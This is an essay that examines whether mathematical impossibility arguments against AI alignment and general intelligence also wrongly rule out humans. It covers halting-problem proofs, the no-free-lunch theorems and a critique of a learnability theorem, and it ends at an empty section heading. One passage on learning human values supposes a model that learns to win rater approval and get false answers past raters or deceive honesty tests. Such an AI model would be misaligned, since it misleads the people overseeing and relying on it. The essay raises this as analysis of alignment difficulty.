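# Do impossibility arguments about AI alignment also rule out humans?

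## What the impossibility arguments claim and how the human test works

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system act according to what people intend or value. A system that competently pursues something else is misaligned, even if it looks useful.

Most people who work on alignment treat it as an engineering problem and disagree about how hard it is. Some writers think mathematics has already shown that it can't be solved. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), a team whose senior author is Hector Zenil has shown from mathematical principles that any AI system with general intelligence will explore behaviour nobody planned for, which makes "perfect guaranteed alignment" impossible. Other writers use theorems to argue that nobody can verify an AI system, teach it human values or keep it from stating falsehoods.

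The human test checks an impossibility argument by replacing the AI system with a person and running the argument again. If the argument now implies that no person can learn a language or keep a promise, it contains a mistake, because people do both. The test is easy to apply because it doesn't require finding the mistake, but that is also its main weakness.

### Every case and any case

An impossibility result is a theorem that no system or method of a stated kind can meet a stated requirement. For example, the main theorem of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is that no universal procedure can certify safe behaviour "infallibly, completely, and tractably". A universal procedure is one program that takes any advanced AI system and returns a verdict on it. The quoted words mean, roughly, that the procedure makes no errors,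 leaves no system undecided, and needs only a feasible amount of computing. The theorem does not cover a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that handles only systems whose builders made them easy to check.

Many theorems in this area descend from one result about ordinary computer programs. Here is a program that looks for an even number that is not the sum of two primes:

```
n = 4
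while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
stop
```

It stops only if it finds such a number. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists, so anyone who could tell whether these four lines ever stop would settle the conjecture. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single program can do this correctly for every program and input.

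The proof is short. Number all possible programs and write down how each behaves on input 1, input 2 and so on. A corner of the table might look like this, with an extra row at the bottom:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **stops** | runs forever | stops | stops |
| Program 2 | runs forever | **runs forever** | stops | runs forever |
| Program 3 | stops | stops | **stops** | runs forever |
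| Program 4 | runs forever | stops | runs forever | **runs forever** |
| Program D | runs forever | stops | runs forever | stops |

Suppose some checker could fill in every cell correctly. Then a programmer could write a program D that takes input *n*, uses the checker to find what program *n* does on input *n*, and does the opposite. D differs from program 1 on input 1, from program 2 on input 2, and so on down the diagonal. But the table has a row for every program, including D, so D would have to differ from its own row. This is a contradiction, so no such checker exists.

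Logicians call this method diagonalisation: build one object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. They call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single program answers it correctly for every input, and a function computable if some program that always finishes can work it out. The method works on other lists too. Take any list of always-finishing programs that answer numbered questions, and define the right answer to question *n* as something other than what program *n* gives. Every program on the list is now wrong at least once. (Possibly only once! The construction guarantees one error per program and no more.)

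Turing proved that no single method can decide whether every program halts, but many individual cases can still be decided. A program that counts down from ten to zero, for example, clearly stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settles the halting question for all Turing machines, which are very simple model computers, with five internal states and a blank tape to start from. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state machines, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. There are over sixteen trillion five-state machines, and a way of listing them that skips the redundant ones left 181,385,789. The team wrote many partial checkers, each of which works for some large family of machines. Thirteen machines were not covered by any checker and each needed its own proof. One of the thirteen enters its endless loop only after more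 than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The longest run that does end takes 47,176,870 steps. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, confirmed the whole result.

Some individual cases cannot be settled from a given set of axioms, however long one works on them. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a machine with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and stops if it finds one. By a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, those axioms, if they are consistent, cannot prove that the machine runs forever. Many other cases are routine, and Turing's theorem does not help tell the two kinds apart.

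For alignment, it matters a lot whether a theorem rules out a test that works for every system or rules out proving any system aligned. In *if we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a thread on the forum LessWrong about whether anyone could prove alignment impossible, one commenter pointed out that people don't need a tester for all possible AI systems, only one aligned AI. To rule that out, a theorem would have to show that nobody can prove *any* system aligned, and the commenter knew of no result of that form for any problem.

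A worst-case result is about the hardest instances a definition allows, which need not resemble anything met in practice. Program D, for example, is built from the checker it defeats, unlike ordinary software. Programmers have built tools that can prove that Windows device drivers finish their work, and that answer "unknown" when they can't find a proof. A result about ordinary cases would have to specify which programs turn up and how often, and then how often the checker fails on them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, concedes that the verification theorems cited there are "general worst-case results", but holds that they are the right ones for anybody who wants a general guarantee. That is fair for such a guarantee, and worst cases also stop being rare when attackers search for them.

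### What a survey of these results found

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than forty results and sorted them by type of obstacle. Deduction results, such as Turing's and Gödel's, limit what can be proved or computed. Induction results arise because finite experience fits many patterns, which continue in different ways. Indistinguishability results concern different inner workings that produce exactly the same visible behaviour; their example is inferring a person's preferences from their actions. Trade-off results concern goals that can each be achieved, but not together. For example, Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no way of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Intractability results concern tasks that are possible in principle but require too many resources in practice.

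The sorting is useful because different problems need different remedies. More data helps a learner that has too little experience, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that always predict the same data.

Brcic and Yampolskiy draw fairly modest conclusions from the collection. They found that some of the theorems are too specific to apply widely or carry implicit assumptions that limit their use. One result is that an advanced system's decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible, but it takes "explanation" to mean "proof". Another, on the unpredictability of superhuman AI, depends on a definition of superhuman intelligence that its proof never states. It also rules out only precise and consistent prediction, not good-enough prediction some of the time. Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded that the deduction results as a group rule out 100% guarantees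 of safety but leave probabilistic ones attainable. They did not settle how high a probability would be enough. Their assessment carries some weight because several of the results are Yampolskiy's own, and he has no obvious motive to play them down.

Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves applied a version of the human test to one of Yampolskiy's proofs, which is meant to show that humanity cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence. The proof concerns what they call explicit control, where an agent takes orders literally and carries them out. Nothing the agent does counts as obeying an order like "disobey this order". But a human employee can't obey that order either, and Brcic and Yampolskiy noted that the proof covers any sufficiently complex agent, "including humans", and even a person's control over himself or herself. They called this counter-intuitive and asked for more work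 on the proof's assumptions.

### The test, step by step

The general form of the move is much older than computers. Philosophers say that an argument "proves too much" when the same reasoning would also establish something false. Anselm, in the eleventh century, argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, that existing is greater than not existing, and that God therefore exists. Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, uses the reply by Anselm's critic Gaunilo as an example: reasoning of the same form would prove that there is a perfect island. In *Proving Too Much* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes the appeal of the method. Faced with an argument against abortion that leaned on the Golden Rule, Alexander skipped the question of what its terms meant and noticed that the same reasoning would deny the police any right to prevent a rape. (Turing made a similar move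 in 1950 against the claim that Gödel's theorem limits machines and not people.)

Applied to AI, the test goes like this:

1. The argument concludes that no system of kind K can meet requirement R.
2. A person, put in the AI system's role, is a system of kind K.
3. So if the argument is sound, no person can meet R.
4. At least one person plainly does meet R.
5. So the argument is not sound.

Line 4 needs only one actual example. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter doubted that anyone could rule out an arrangement of matter that wants good outcomes, and wrote that "we already have a demonstrated configuration that wants it, which we call 'you'".

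Two replies in *if we had known the atmosphere would ignite* show where such a test can fail. In one, the person who had started the thread wanted a proof that nobody can *guarantee* alignment at every level of intelligence. That is a different R, and a decent human being doesn't satisfy it, because nobody has guaranteed that person's alignment either, least of all at ten thousand times the speed and with the temptations that would bring. In the other, a commenter objected to line 2 because silicon chips and living cells are physically very different. They are, but whether that matters depends on K. If a theorem covers everything that computes, the difference in material doesn't matter unless it means that people do something other than compute. If the argument relies on how chips behave, the objection is a good one.

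*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), a post on a researcher's blog, concludes more modestly from the human example that "some level of alignment" to some moral code is possible for generally intelligent agents. That claim is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whose code it is and whether any training method that a company could run would produce the same result.

The person also has to take the same role as the AI system, which is easy to get wrong. An AI system might be the thing under inspection, the inspector, or a learner. In the claim that no procedure can certify every AI system as safe, the AI system is under inspection, so the parallel claim is that no procedure can certify every person as safe. That claim is not absurd, since parents already hire babysitters without a guarantee that they are safe. Replying that plenty of people *are* safe changes the requirement from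 certified safety to safety.

Arguments about learning human values reverse the roles, so the AI system is the learner and a person is what it studies. The human test for these arguments replaces the AI system with a second person, who is trying to work out what the first one wants.

A participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that an aligned AI might have to predict its own future behaviour to stay on course, and that such prediction may be impossible in general. By the same reasoning, a person would have to forecast their own conduct before they could keep a promise. Nobody can do this completely, yet some people keep promises for forty years. So if the requirement is to stay on course, the argument implies that people can't keep promises, which is false. If the requirement is to prove in advance that one will never leave the course, people don't meet it, and their example doesn't refute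 the argument.

### What a failed test leaves open

An argument that fails the human test has something wrong with it, but the test alone doesn't show what. Mizrahi distinguishes three things that the charge of proving too much can mean: a critic who accepts the argument's form must conclude that a premise is false, one who accepts the premises must conclude that the form is invalid, and a critic may mean only that the premises give weaker support than they seemed to. Gaunilo's island, for example, persuaded many readers that Anselm's argument was flawed, but philosophers still disagree about what the flaw is.

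If an impossibility argument relies on a correctly proved theorem, the fault lies in how the argument applies the theorem to the world. Either real systems don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, or the theorem's requirement is stricter than the everyday word ("safe", "aligned", "controlled") that replaces it in the conclusion. If the proof is incorrect, the fault may be anywhere in the argument.

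Putting a person into an impossibility argument can end in four ways:

1. A false premise. The argument relies on an assumption that is true of neither people nor machines, for instance that a learner starts out with no leaning towards any pattern over any other. The theorem may be perfectly good mathematics about something that doesn't exist.
2. An overdrawn conclusion. The theorem holds for people and machines, and the sentence that someone has hung on it is too strong. The proof about explicit control ends here: nobody can obey every conceivable order, and employers still manage to direct their staff.
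3. A shared limit. The theorem binds both, and people bear the cost. Nothing false about people follows, so the argument passes the test.
4. A human escape. People meet the requirement, but through something that a machine may lack, so line 2 of the test is false. The argument may then be right about machines, and the work lies in finding out what the something is and whether anyone could build it.

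*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) gives a straightforward example of a limit that humans and AI systems share. One of its theorems is that for any checker there is some truth the checker will never confirm, whatever prompt it receives. A companion theorem extends this to systems that can read only a limited amount of text at a time. The paper says that AI systems are limited "in ways similar to humans", and may still prove things that no human has proved. Mathematicians have worked under that limit since 1931 with little apparent trouble. A limit on certifying safety is harder to live with. Because societies can't certify people, they use references, audits, courts and prisons, which work partly because one person can do only so much damage before somebody notices.

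A single theorem can fall into more than one of these categories, depending on what people conclude from it. The theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* is a shared limit if it is taken to mean that no procedure certifies every system, since no procedure certifies every person either. The claim that no AI system can be safe is an overdrawn conclusion from the same theorem, as the babysitter example shows.

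## The no-free-lunch theorems and the claim that general intelligence is impossible

Some writers think nobody will ever need to align a generally intelligent machine because no such machine can exist. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, describes the argument that the no-free-lunch theorems about learning rule out fully general intelligence, and that worries about it are therefore overblown. David Wolpert proved these theorems in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. They are mathematically sound, and the smallest case takes a minute to check by hand.

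### Three inputs, two labels

A learner has to find an unknown rule that assigns "yes" or "no" to each of three inputs. Eight rules are possible. (The last two columns give each rule a weight, meaning how likely it is relative to the others.)

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 5 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
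| yes | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | no | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the learner sees that inputs 1 and 2 both get "yes". Only the top two rows fit. One has "yes" for input 3 and the other has "no", so if all eight rules are equally likely, the learner has learned nothing about input 3 from the examples. Any other pair of answers also leaves two rules that differ on input 3. A learner that expects patterns to continue gets input 3 right for four of the eight rules, and so does a learner that expects patterns to break.

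More data doesn't help with the inputs that remain unseen. With *n* inputs and *k* possible answers, there are *k*ⁿ rules. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that someone who starts by giving every rule equal credence and then sees *m* examples will give equal credence to the *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules that still fit. For each unseen input, those rules divide evenly among the possible answers.

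*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved the general version for learning. It measured a method's error only on cases outside its training examples. For any two methods A and B, there are then, loosely speaking, "as many" rules on which A has the lower error as rules on which B does. For example, cross-validation is the standard practice of trying several methods on data held back from training and choosing the one that predicts it best. Averaged over all possible rules, it has the same error as anti-cross-validation, even though anti-cross-validation chooses the method that predicts the held-back data worst.

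Across all possible histories, prediction methods tie not only on their average number of mistakes but also on how often they make each number of mistakes. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of somebody who gets a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier days, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

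Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem about search, where the task is to find the input with the lowest cost by trying inputs one at a time. A search method is a rule for choosing the next input in light of the results so far. Write *f* for the function that gives each input its cost, *a* for the search method and *d* for the list of costs it finds in *m* distinct tries. Then the sum

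Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*), taken over all possible *f*,

is the same for every *a*. So a method that always heads downhill finds low costs no faster, on average, than one that heads uphill or one that picks inputs at random.

### What happens when the weights are unequal

In the last column of the table, the two rules with uniform answers have five times the weight of any other rule. After two "yes" examples, the rules that fit have weights of 5 and 1, so input 3 gets "yes" with probability 5/6. The learners are unchanged, but overall the one that expects patterns to continue is now right 75% of the time, and the one that expects them to break is right 25% of the time.

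Other weights would reverse this. If the two fives move to yes-yes-no and no-no-yes, the learner that expects patterns to break scores 75%. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) stresses that it isn't enough to point out that real problems aren't all equally likely. One also has to know which problems are more likely and choose a method that suits them. Wolpert and Macready had already granted in 1997 that the problems practitioners face "will not have a flat prior", meaning that the problems won't all have equal weight. They showed that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. Its overall chance of a good result is the sum, over all problems, of the chance of meeting each problem times the chance of a good result on it.

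Search needs a further kind of regularity. The weights in the last column treat the three inputs alike, so they give a searcher no reason to try one input before another. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions if and only if shuffling any function's costs among the inputs always gives a function that is also in the set. They argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, shuffling the altitudes on a map of the Alps produces something that doesn't look like a map of any mountains.

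(The theorem by Iris van Rooij and colleagues against learning human-like intelligence from data raises a similar question about which problems its proof allows.)

### From the theorem to "no general intelligence"

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly smarter than people designs a smarter one, which designs a smarter one still. One of his premises was that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He thought the no-free-lunch theorem established this, because no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

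By the same reasoning, no person can beat chance across all possible problems either. Yet many people learn to read, cook and drive, so this limit doesn't prevent competence at a wide range of real tasks. The argument against general intelligence fails because it assumes that real-world problems are an even sample of all possible problems.

Humans would not escape the theorems even if their reasoning weren't algorithmic. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorems cover only fixed rules for getting from data to conclusions, and perhaps everyday human reasoning isn't one. But if every possible set of answers is equally likely, the seen answers carry no information about the unseen ones, and nobody can predict them better than chance, by algorithm or otherwise. In such a world, as MIRI points out in its reply, someone who has watched a coin come up heads a thousand times and tails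 never should still bet evenly on the next toss. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe equal weighting as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. That assumption is false of our world, for people and machines alike. Wolpert never asserted it, and he wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

Nobody has proved that the world will stay regular, a problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Wolpert argues that anyone using a learning method must show that the true weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify equal weights, and even the assumption that learning problems occur with any fixed probabilities. They seem to have the stronger argument, but the human test doesn't depend on this dispute. People learned to farm and navigate without solving Hume's problem, and a machine doesn't need to solve it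 either.

Yudkowsky also argued that generality comes in degrees. His example is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of coming up heads, so after four heads and no tails, it gives tails a 1/6 chance. A program that always predicts a 73% chance of heads does perfectly with one kind of coin. Laplace's rule does nearly as well with that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it also copes with every other bias, losing very little if the coin is fair. A person is more general again, because a person notices that heads-tails-tails keeps repeating, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. Yudkowsky put Solomonoff induction at the top of the scale. It is an idealised method, which no computer could run, that considers every possible program as an explanation of the data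 and favours the short ones.

None of these methods beats chance across all possible sequences. But some can handle far more of the sequences that occur in our world than others can, and that is the sense of "general" that matters for an intelligence explosion. Humans, for example, are more general than octopuses in this sense, and have walked on the Moon even though their ancestors never faced that environment.

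Chollet also made an empirical argument that a human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use eight limbs. Yudkowsky allowed that this could be true of the parts of the brain that control movement, but he expected that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learned to fly aeroplanes. The no-free-lunch theorem has no bearing on this disagreement.

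The theorem also allows for abilities far above human ones. For example, it is compatible with an AI that prints a brilliant original paper every few minutes, day and night, in every field of science, a case described in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an explainer posted on LessWrong.

### LeCun, Hassabis and whether people are general

Chollet could reply that people aren't general either, and his essay describes human intelligence as specialised in the problem of being human. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, made the same claim in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast that people only think of themselves as general and that "it's simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which he said people are bad at because their memory is too small to explore the tree of possible moves.

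Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he argued that brains, like today's large AI models, are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that humans, who evolved to hunt and gather, had invented the game at all.

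Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is too strong, because being able to run any program is different from being able to learn any program from examples. Diagonalisation gives a counterexample for any predictor that is a program and always finishes. The counterexample is a sequence built by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. The sequence is computable, but the predictor is wrong about it every time, however much memory and data it has. A commenter on *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* gives essentially this construction. However, this is a worst case and shows little about how broad a useful system can be.

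Two months later, LeCun and his co-authors set out their full position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". They say that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, limited time, memory and attention confine people to a tiny fraction of the possible problems. They use the no-free-lunch theorem to reject any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that covers everything computable. Instead, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

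This position passes the human test, because nobody is competent at every possible problem and LeCun accepts the conclusion for people too.

But the conclusion then has little bearing on AI. If "general" means good at every possible problem, no AI will ever be general, but neither are people, who invented agriculture and nuclear weapons. Goldfeder and colleagues write that AI "does not need to be general to still be groundbreaking and powerful". The system they want to build would, by definition, be able to learn to beat people at anything people do, including persuasion and AI research. Anyone who worried about aligning AGI should worry just as much about aligning this system, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what to call "general".

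The remaining substantive claim is that specialists will beat generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues think separate systems should fold our proteins and our laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They argue that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves next to nothing for each. This argument doesn't follow from the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about averages over problems and doesn't involve energy. It also assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. They concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and that a broad system could match a specialist by developing specialised internal parts. Given the second concession, it's hard to see what result would count against the claim that specialists will win.

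### Every learner has an inductive bias

A weaker theorem needs no assumption about weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that for every method that works from data alone, there is some learning problem on which it does badly and another method does well. The idea of the proof is to choose a rule that contradicts the method's guesses, then compare the method with another that happens to guess that rule from the start.

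So every learner that succeeds has an inductive bias, assumptions that lead it to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. People have such biases too. A toddler who hears "rabbit" while an adult points at one takes the word to mean the animal, not its ears or the lawn it is sitting on.

The no-free-lunch theorems are useful for checking explanations of why neural networks generalise well. The ability to represent almost any function can't be the reason, because a network that can represent the right continuation of the data can also represent all the wrong ones. An explanation has to state which functions the network tends to learn and why so many real-world problems have answers of that kind.

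Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of this form in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, where the regularity is compressibility. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Almost all possible data is incompressible. At most one in a million random strings of bits has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string. Real datasets, however, are highly compressible.

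Their experiments suggest that neural networks also favor simplicity. The team rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks still preferred the correct labels to random ones. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially higher probability to simpler number sequences. Untrained language models with random weights also preferred simple sequences. This is some evidence against the idea that each kind of problem needs its own specialized learner, since one broad preference for simplicity helped on data that the designers never had in mind.

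Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes the general recipe as a "soft" inductive bias, where the learner considers a very wide range of hypotheses but mildly prefers the simpler ones that fit the data. However, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor favours short descriptions under *some* measure of length. Saying that a network prefers simple functions therefore explains nothing unless one also says which measure of simplicity is meant and why real problems are simple on that measure.

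### What this means for learning human values

Developers train AI systems on human judgments about some cases and hope the systems will extend those judgments correctly to other cases. The no-free-lunch theorems don't show that this can't work. If they did, they would also show that no child could learn what its parents care about and that no program could recognise a cat in a new photograph.

But the hope requires an inductive bias that favours the right rule, and a general preference for simplicity may not be enough. If raters approve or reject a model's answers and are never fooled during training, then "give true answers" and "give answers that raters will approve" fit every example equally well. The two rules lead to different answers only later, when the model can get a false answer past a rater. The model's inductive bias will favour one of these rules or some other rule, and developers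 can't tell which from the success of neural networks on images and airline delays. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the problems they study from failures on inputs unlike the training data, and a powerful system will meet many such inputs.

A child has a head start here, because it has the same kind of brain as its parents and many of the same needs. An AI system may have no such advantage, so this could be a case where people escape a difficulty that machines face. (Inferring what people want from their behaviour alone is harder still, since a separate no-free-lunch result for preferences applies even to an observer who has seen all the behaviour there is.)

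*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes a way to spell out the missing assumptions. In ordinary learning theory, a learner sees sampled examples and then faces more from the same source, under one fixed measure of error. The paper's framework, Aligned-PAC, replaces that single measure with a family of proxies, which are imperfect stand-ins for what people want. Each proxy has its own measure of error, source of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. The question is then how many proxies a learner must see before it does well on the rest of the family. Any guarantee depends on how well the family represents the real objective, and on what connects the proxies the learner has seen to those it hasn't. For instance, a developer who relied on such a guarantee would have to explain why passing honesty tests is evidence about what a system will do when it can deceive its testers.

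## The proof that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data

A preference for simple rules helps a learner only if the learner can find the simple rule that fits. Finding it can take far too much computing, even when it is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) build the central argument of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* on this difficulty. They claim to have proved that nobody can produce human-like or human-level intelligence by learning from data in a feasible amount of time. If they are right, there will be no human-level AI to align for the foreseeable future. An AI system also couldn't learn from examples how people tell right from wrong, since making such judgments is one of the things people do.

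### What the learner has to achieve

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect any number of examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour, both written as strings of zeros and ones. The examples come from a probability distribution, *D*, which describes how often each situation comes up and how people behave in it. The engineer's task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that behaves roughly as people do.

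"Roughly" is a very low bar here. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and a person might show any of eight of them in a given situation. A program that picks at random then does something human-like 0.8% of the time, and the engineer's program only has to do slightly better. In symbols, it needs

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *A* is the program, *s* is a situation drawn from *D*, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation and *B* is the set of all behaviours. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*, where *n* is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The engineer may also fail most of the time, as long as the chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

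Van Rooij and colleagues also grant the engineer error-free data, a guarantee that a suitable program exists, and the use of any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They reason that if the task is infeasible under these conditions, it must also be infeasible for real engineers, who have messier data and higher ambitions.

### How the proof works

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The theorem assumes that no NP-hard problem is tractable. Most experts believe this, and nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, but the assumption is unproved.

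The usual way to show that a new problem is hard is to show that a fast method for solving it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. As the known hard problem, Van Rooij and colleagues use one they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a size limit *k* and examples, each a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some fast program of size *k* or less predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must decide which is true.

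*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that distinguishing the two cases is NP-hard, even though they are so different. In the hard instances, each label is a secret bit, and its string contains pieces of the secret, each scrambled with its own key. Certain groups of pieces are enough to recover the bit. The keys stay the same from one example to the next, so a program can predict the labels by storing the keys for one sufficient group, but a small program has room for only a few keys. Whether a small program exists therefore depends on how small a sufficient group can be, and finding that minimum size is NP-hard.

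The proof that AI-by-Learning is hard, which van Rooij and colleagues call the Ingenia theorem, then goes like this:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its two labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run M on examples from this case, and test the resulting program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this often enough that M almost certainly succeeds at least once if success is possible, and keep the program with the best score.
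5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

Suppose *n* is 10,000 and M's margin is 1/*n*. In the "perfect" case, M will find a program that is right at least 50.01% of the time, and a few hundred million tests are enough to distinguish that from 50%. In the "chance" case, no small program beats 50% by enough to detect with any feasible number of tests. So M would give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, which means M can't exist if no such solution exists.

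### One symbol for two distributions

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the mistake is in step 2. M is assumed to be a method for learning human behaviour. That assumption doesn't imply that M would also work on scrambled secrets, which are unrelated to how people behave.

Van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol, *D*, for two different things. When they explain the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can quickly sample from. Guerzhoy points out that their appendix requires M to succeed "regardless of the distribution", so M would have to be able to learn practically anything that a small program can do. Unsurprisingly, no such method exists, but that doesn't settle whether anyone can learn human behaviour in particular.

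Two standard problems in logic show why this matters. SAT, which is NP-hard, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, such as "x or y or not z". 2-SAT is the special case in which each condition mentions at most two variables, and it can be solved quickly. The hardness of SAT doesn't rule out fast 2-SAT solvers, because a 2-SAT solver doesn't have to work on conditions with three variables. An argument that fast 2-SAT solvers can't exist because SAT is hard would wrongly assume that they could solve any SAT problem. The Ingenia proof contains the same error, with human behaviour in place of 2-SAT.

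Guerzhoy also gives a quick way to see that the proof has a flaw. The proof doesn't use any fact about people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" and leave the rest as it is. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. The altered proof would establish that no feasible method can learn to label such photographs even slightly better than chance. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that chose the right label out of a thousand more than half the time. The same substitution works even for telling bright images from dark ones, which a program can learn to do by adding up each image's pixel values and finding a threshold.

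Like these tasks, human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. Guerzhoy's example is chess, where a model of human moves can ignore every move that breaks the rules.

### Could the proof still be right about people?

Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish tasks with a fixed problem space, such as chess, from human cognition, which can bring any belief to bear on any new problem. They could reply that ImageNet is a fixed task and human behaviour isn't. The difference is real, but the proof doesn't depend on it. The proof represents situations as strings of *n* bits and behaviours as 0 or 1, which would equally well describe a program that labels photos as cats or dogs. They also say the result covers perception on its own, so they can't easily dismiss image recognition as too narrow.

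Another possible reply is that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm. Some examples in *D* would then be as hard to learn as the scrambled secrets. Guerzhoy answers that it is far from obvious that people run arbitrary algorithms. They may use only known ones, and learning gets easier if the data include their written working. Some unlearnable examples also don't matter, because failing to learn them doesn't show a lack of intelligence. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key.

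The low bar for success makes this reply even weaker. The engineer's program only has to beat chance on average over all the situations in *D*, so it can fail on every hard one and make up for it by doing well on greetings and small talk. A program that responds to everything with a minute's silence might pass, since people can fall silent in almost any situation and most random strings of behaviour aren't human-like. This program would be useless, but its success would show that human behaviour is an easy case by this standard.

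Van Rooij and colleagues call AI systems that seem human "decoys". They argue that such systems are wrong in exponentially many situations, and that anyone who finds one very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". AI systems do behave unlike people on some tests. But a program that errs in 1% of 2ⁿ situations also errs in exponentially many, and it beats chance by a huge margin. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out even a poor imitation.

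### Children and evolution

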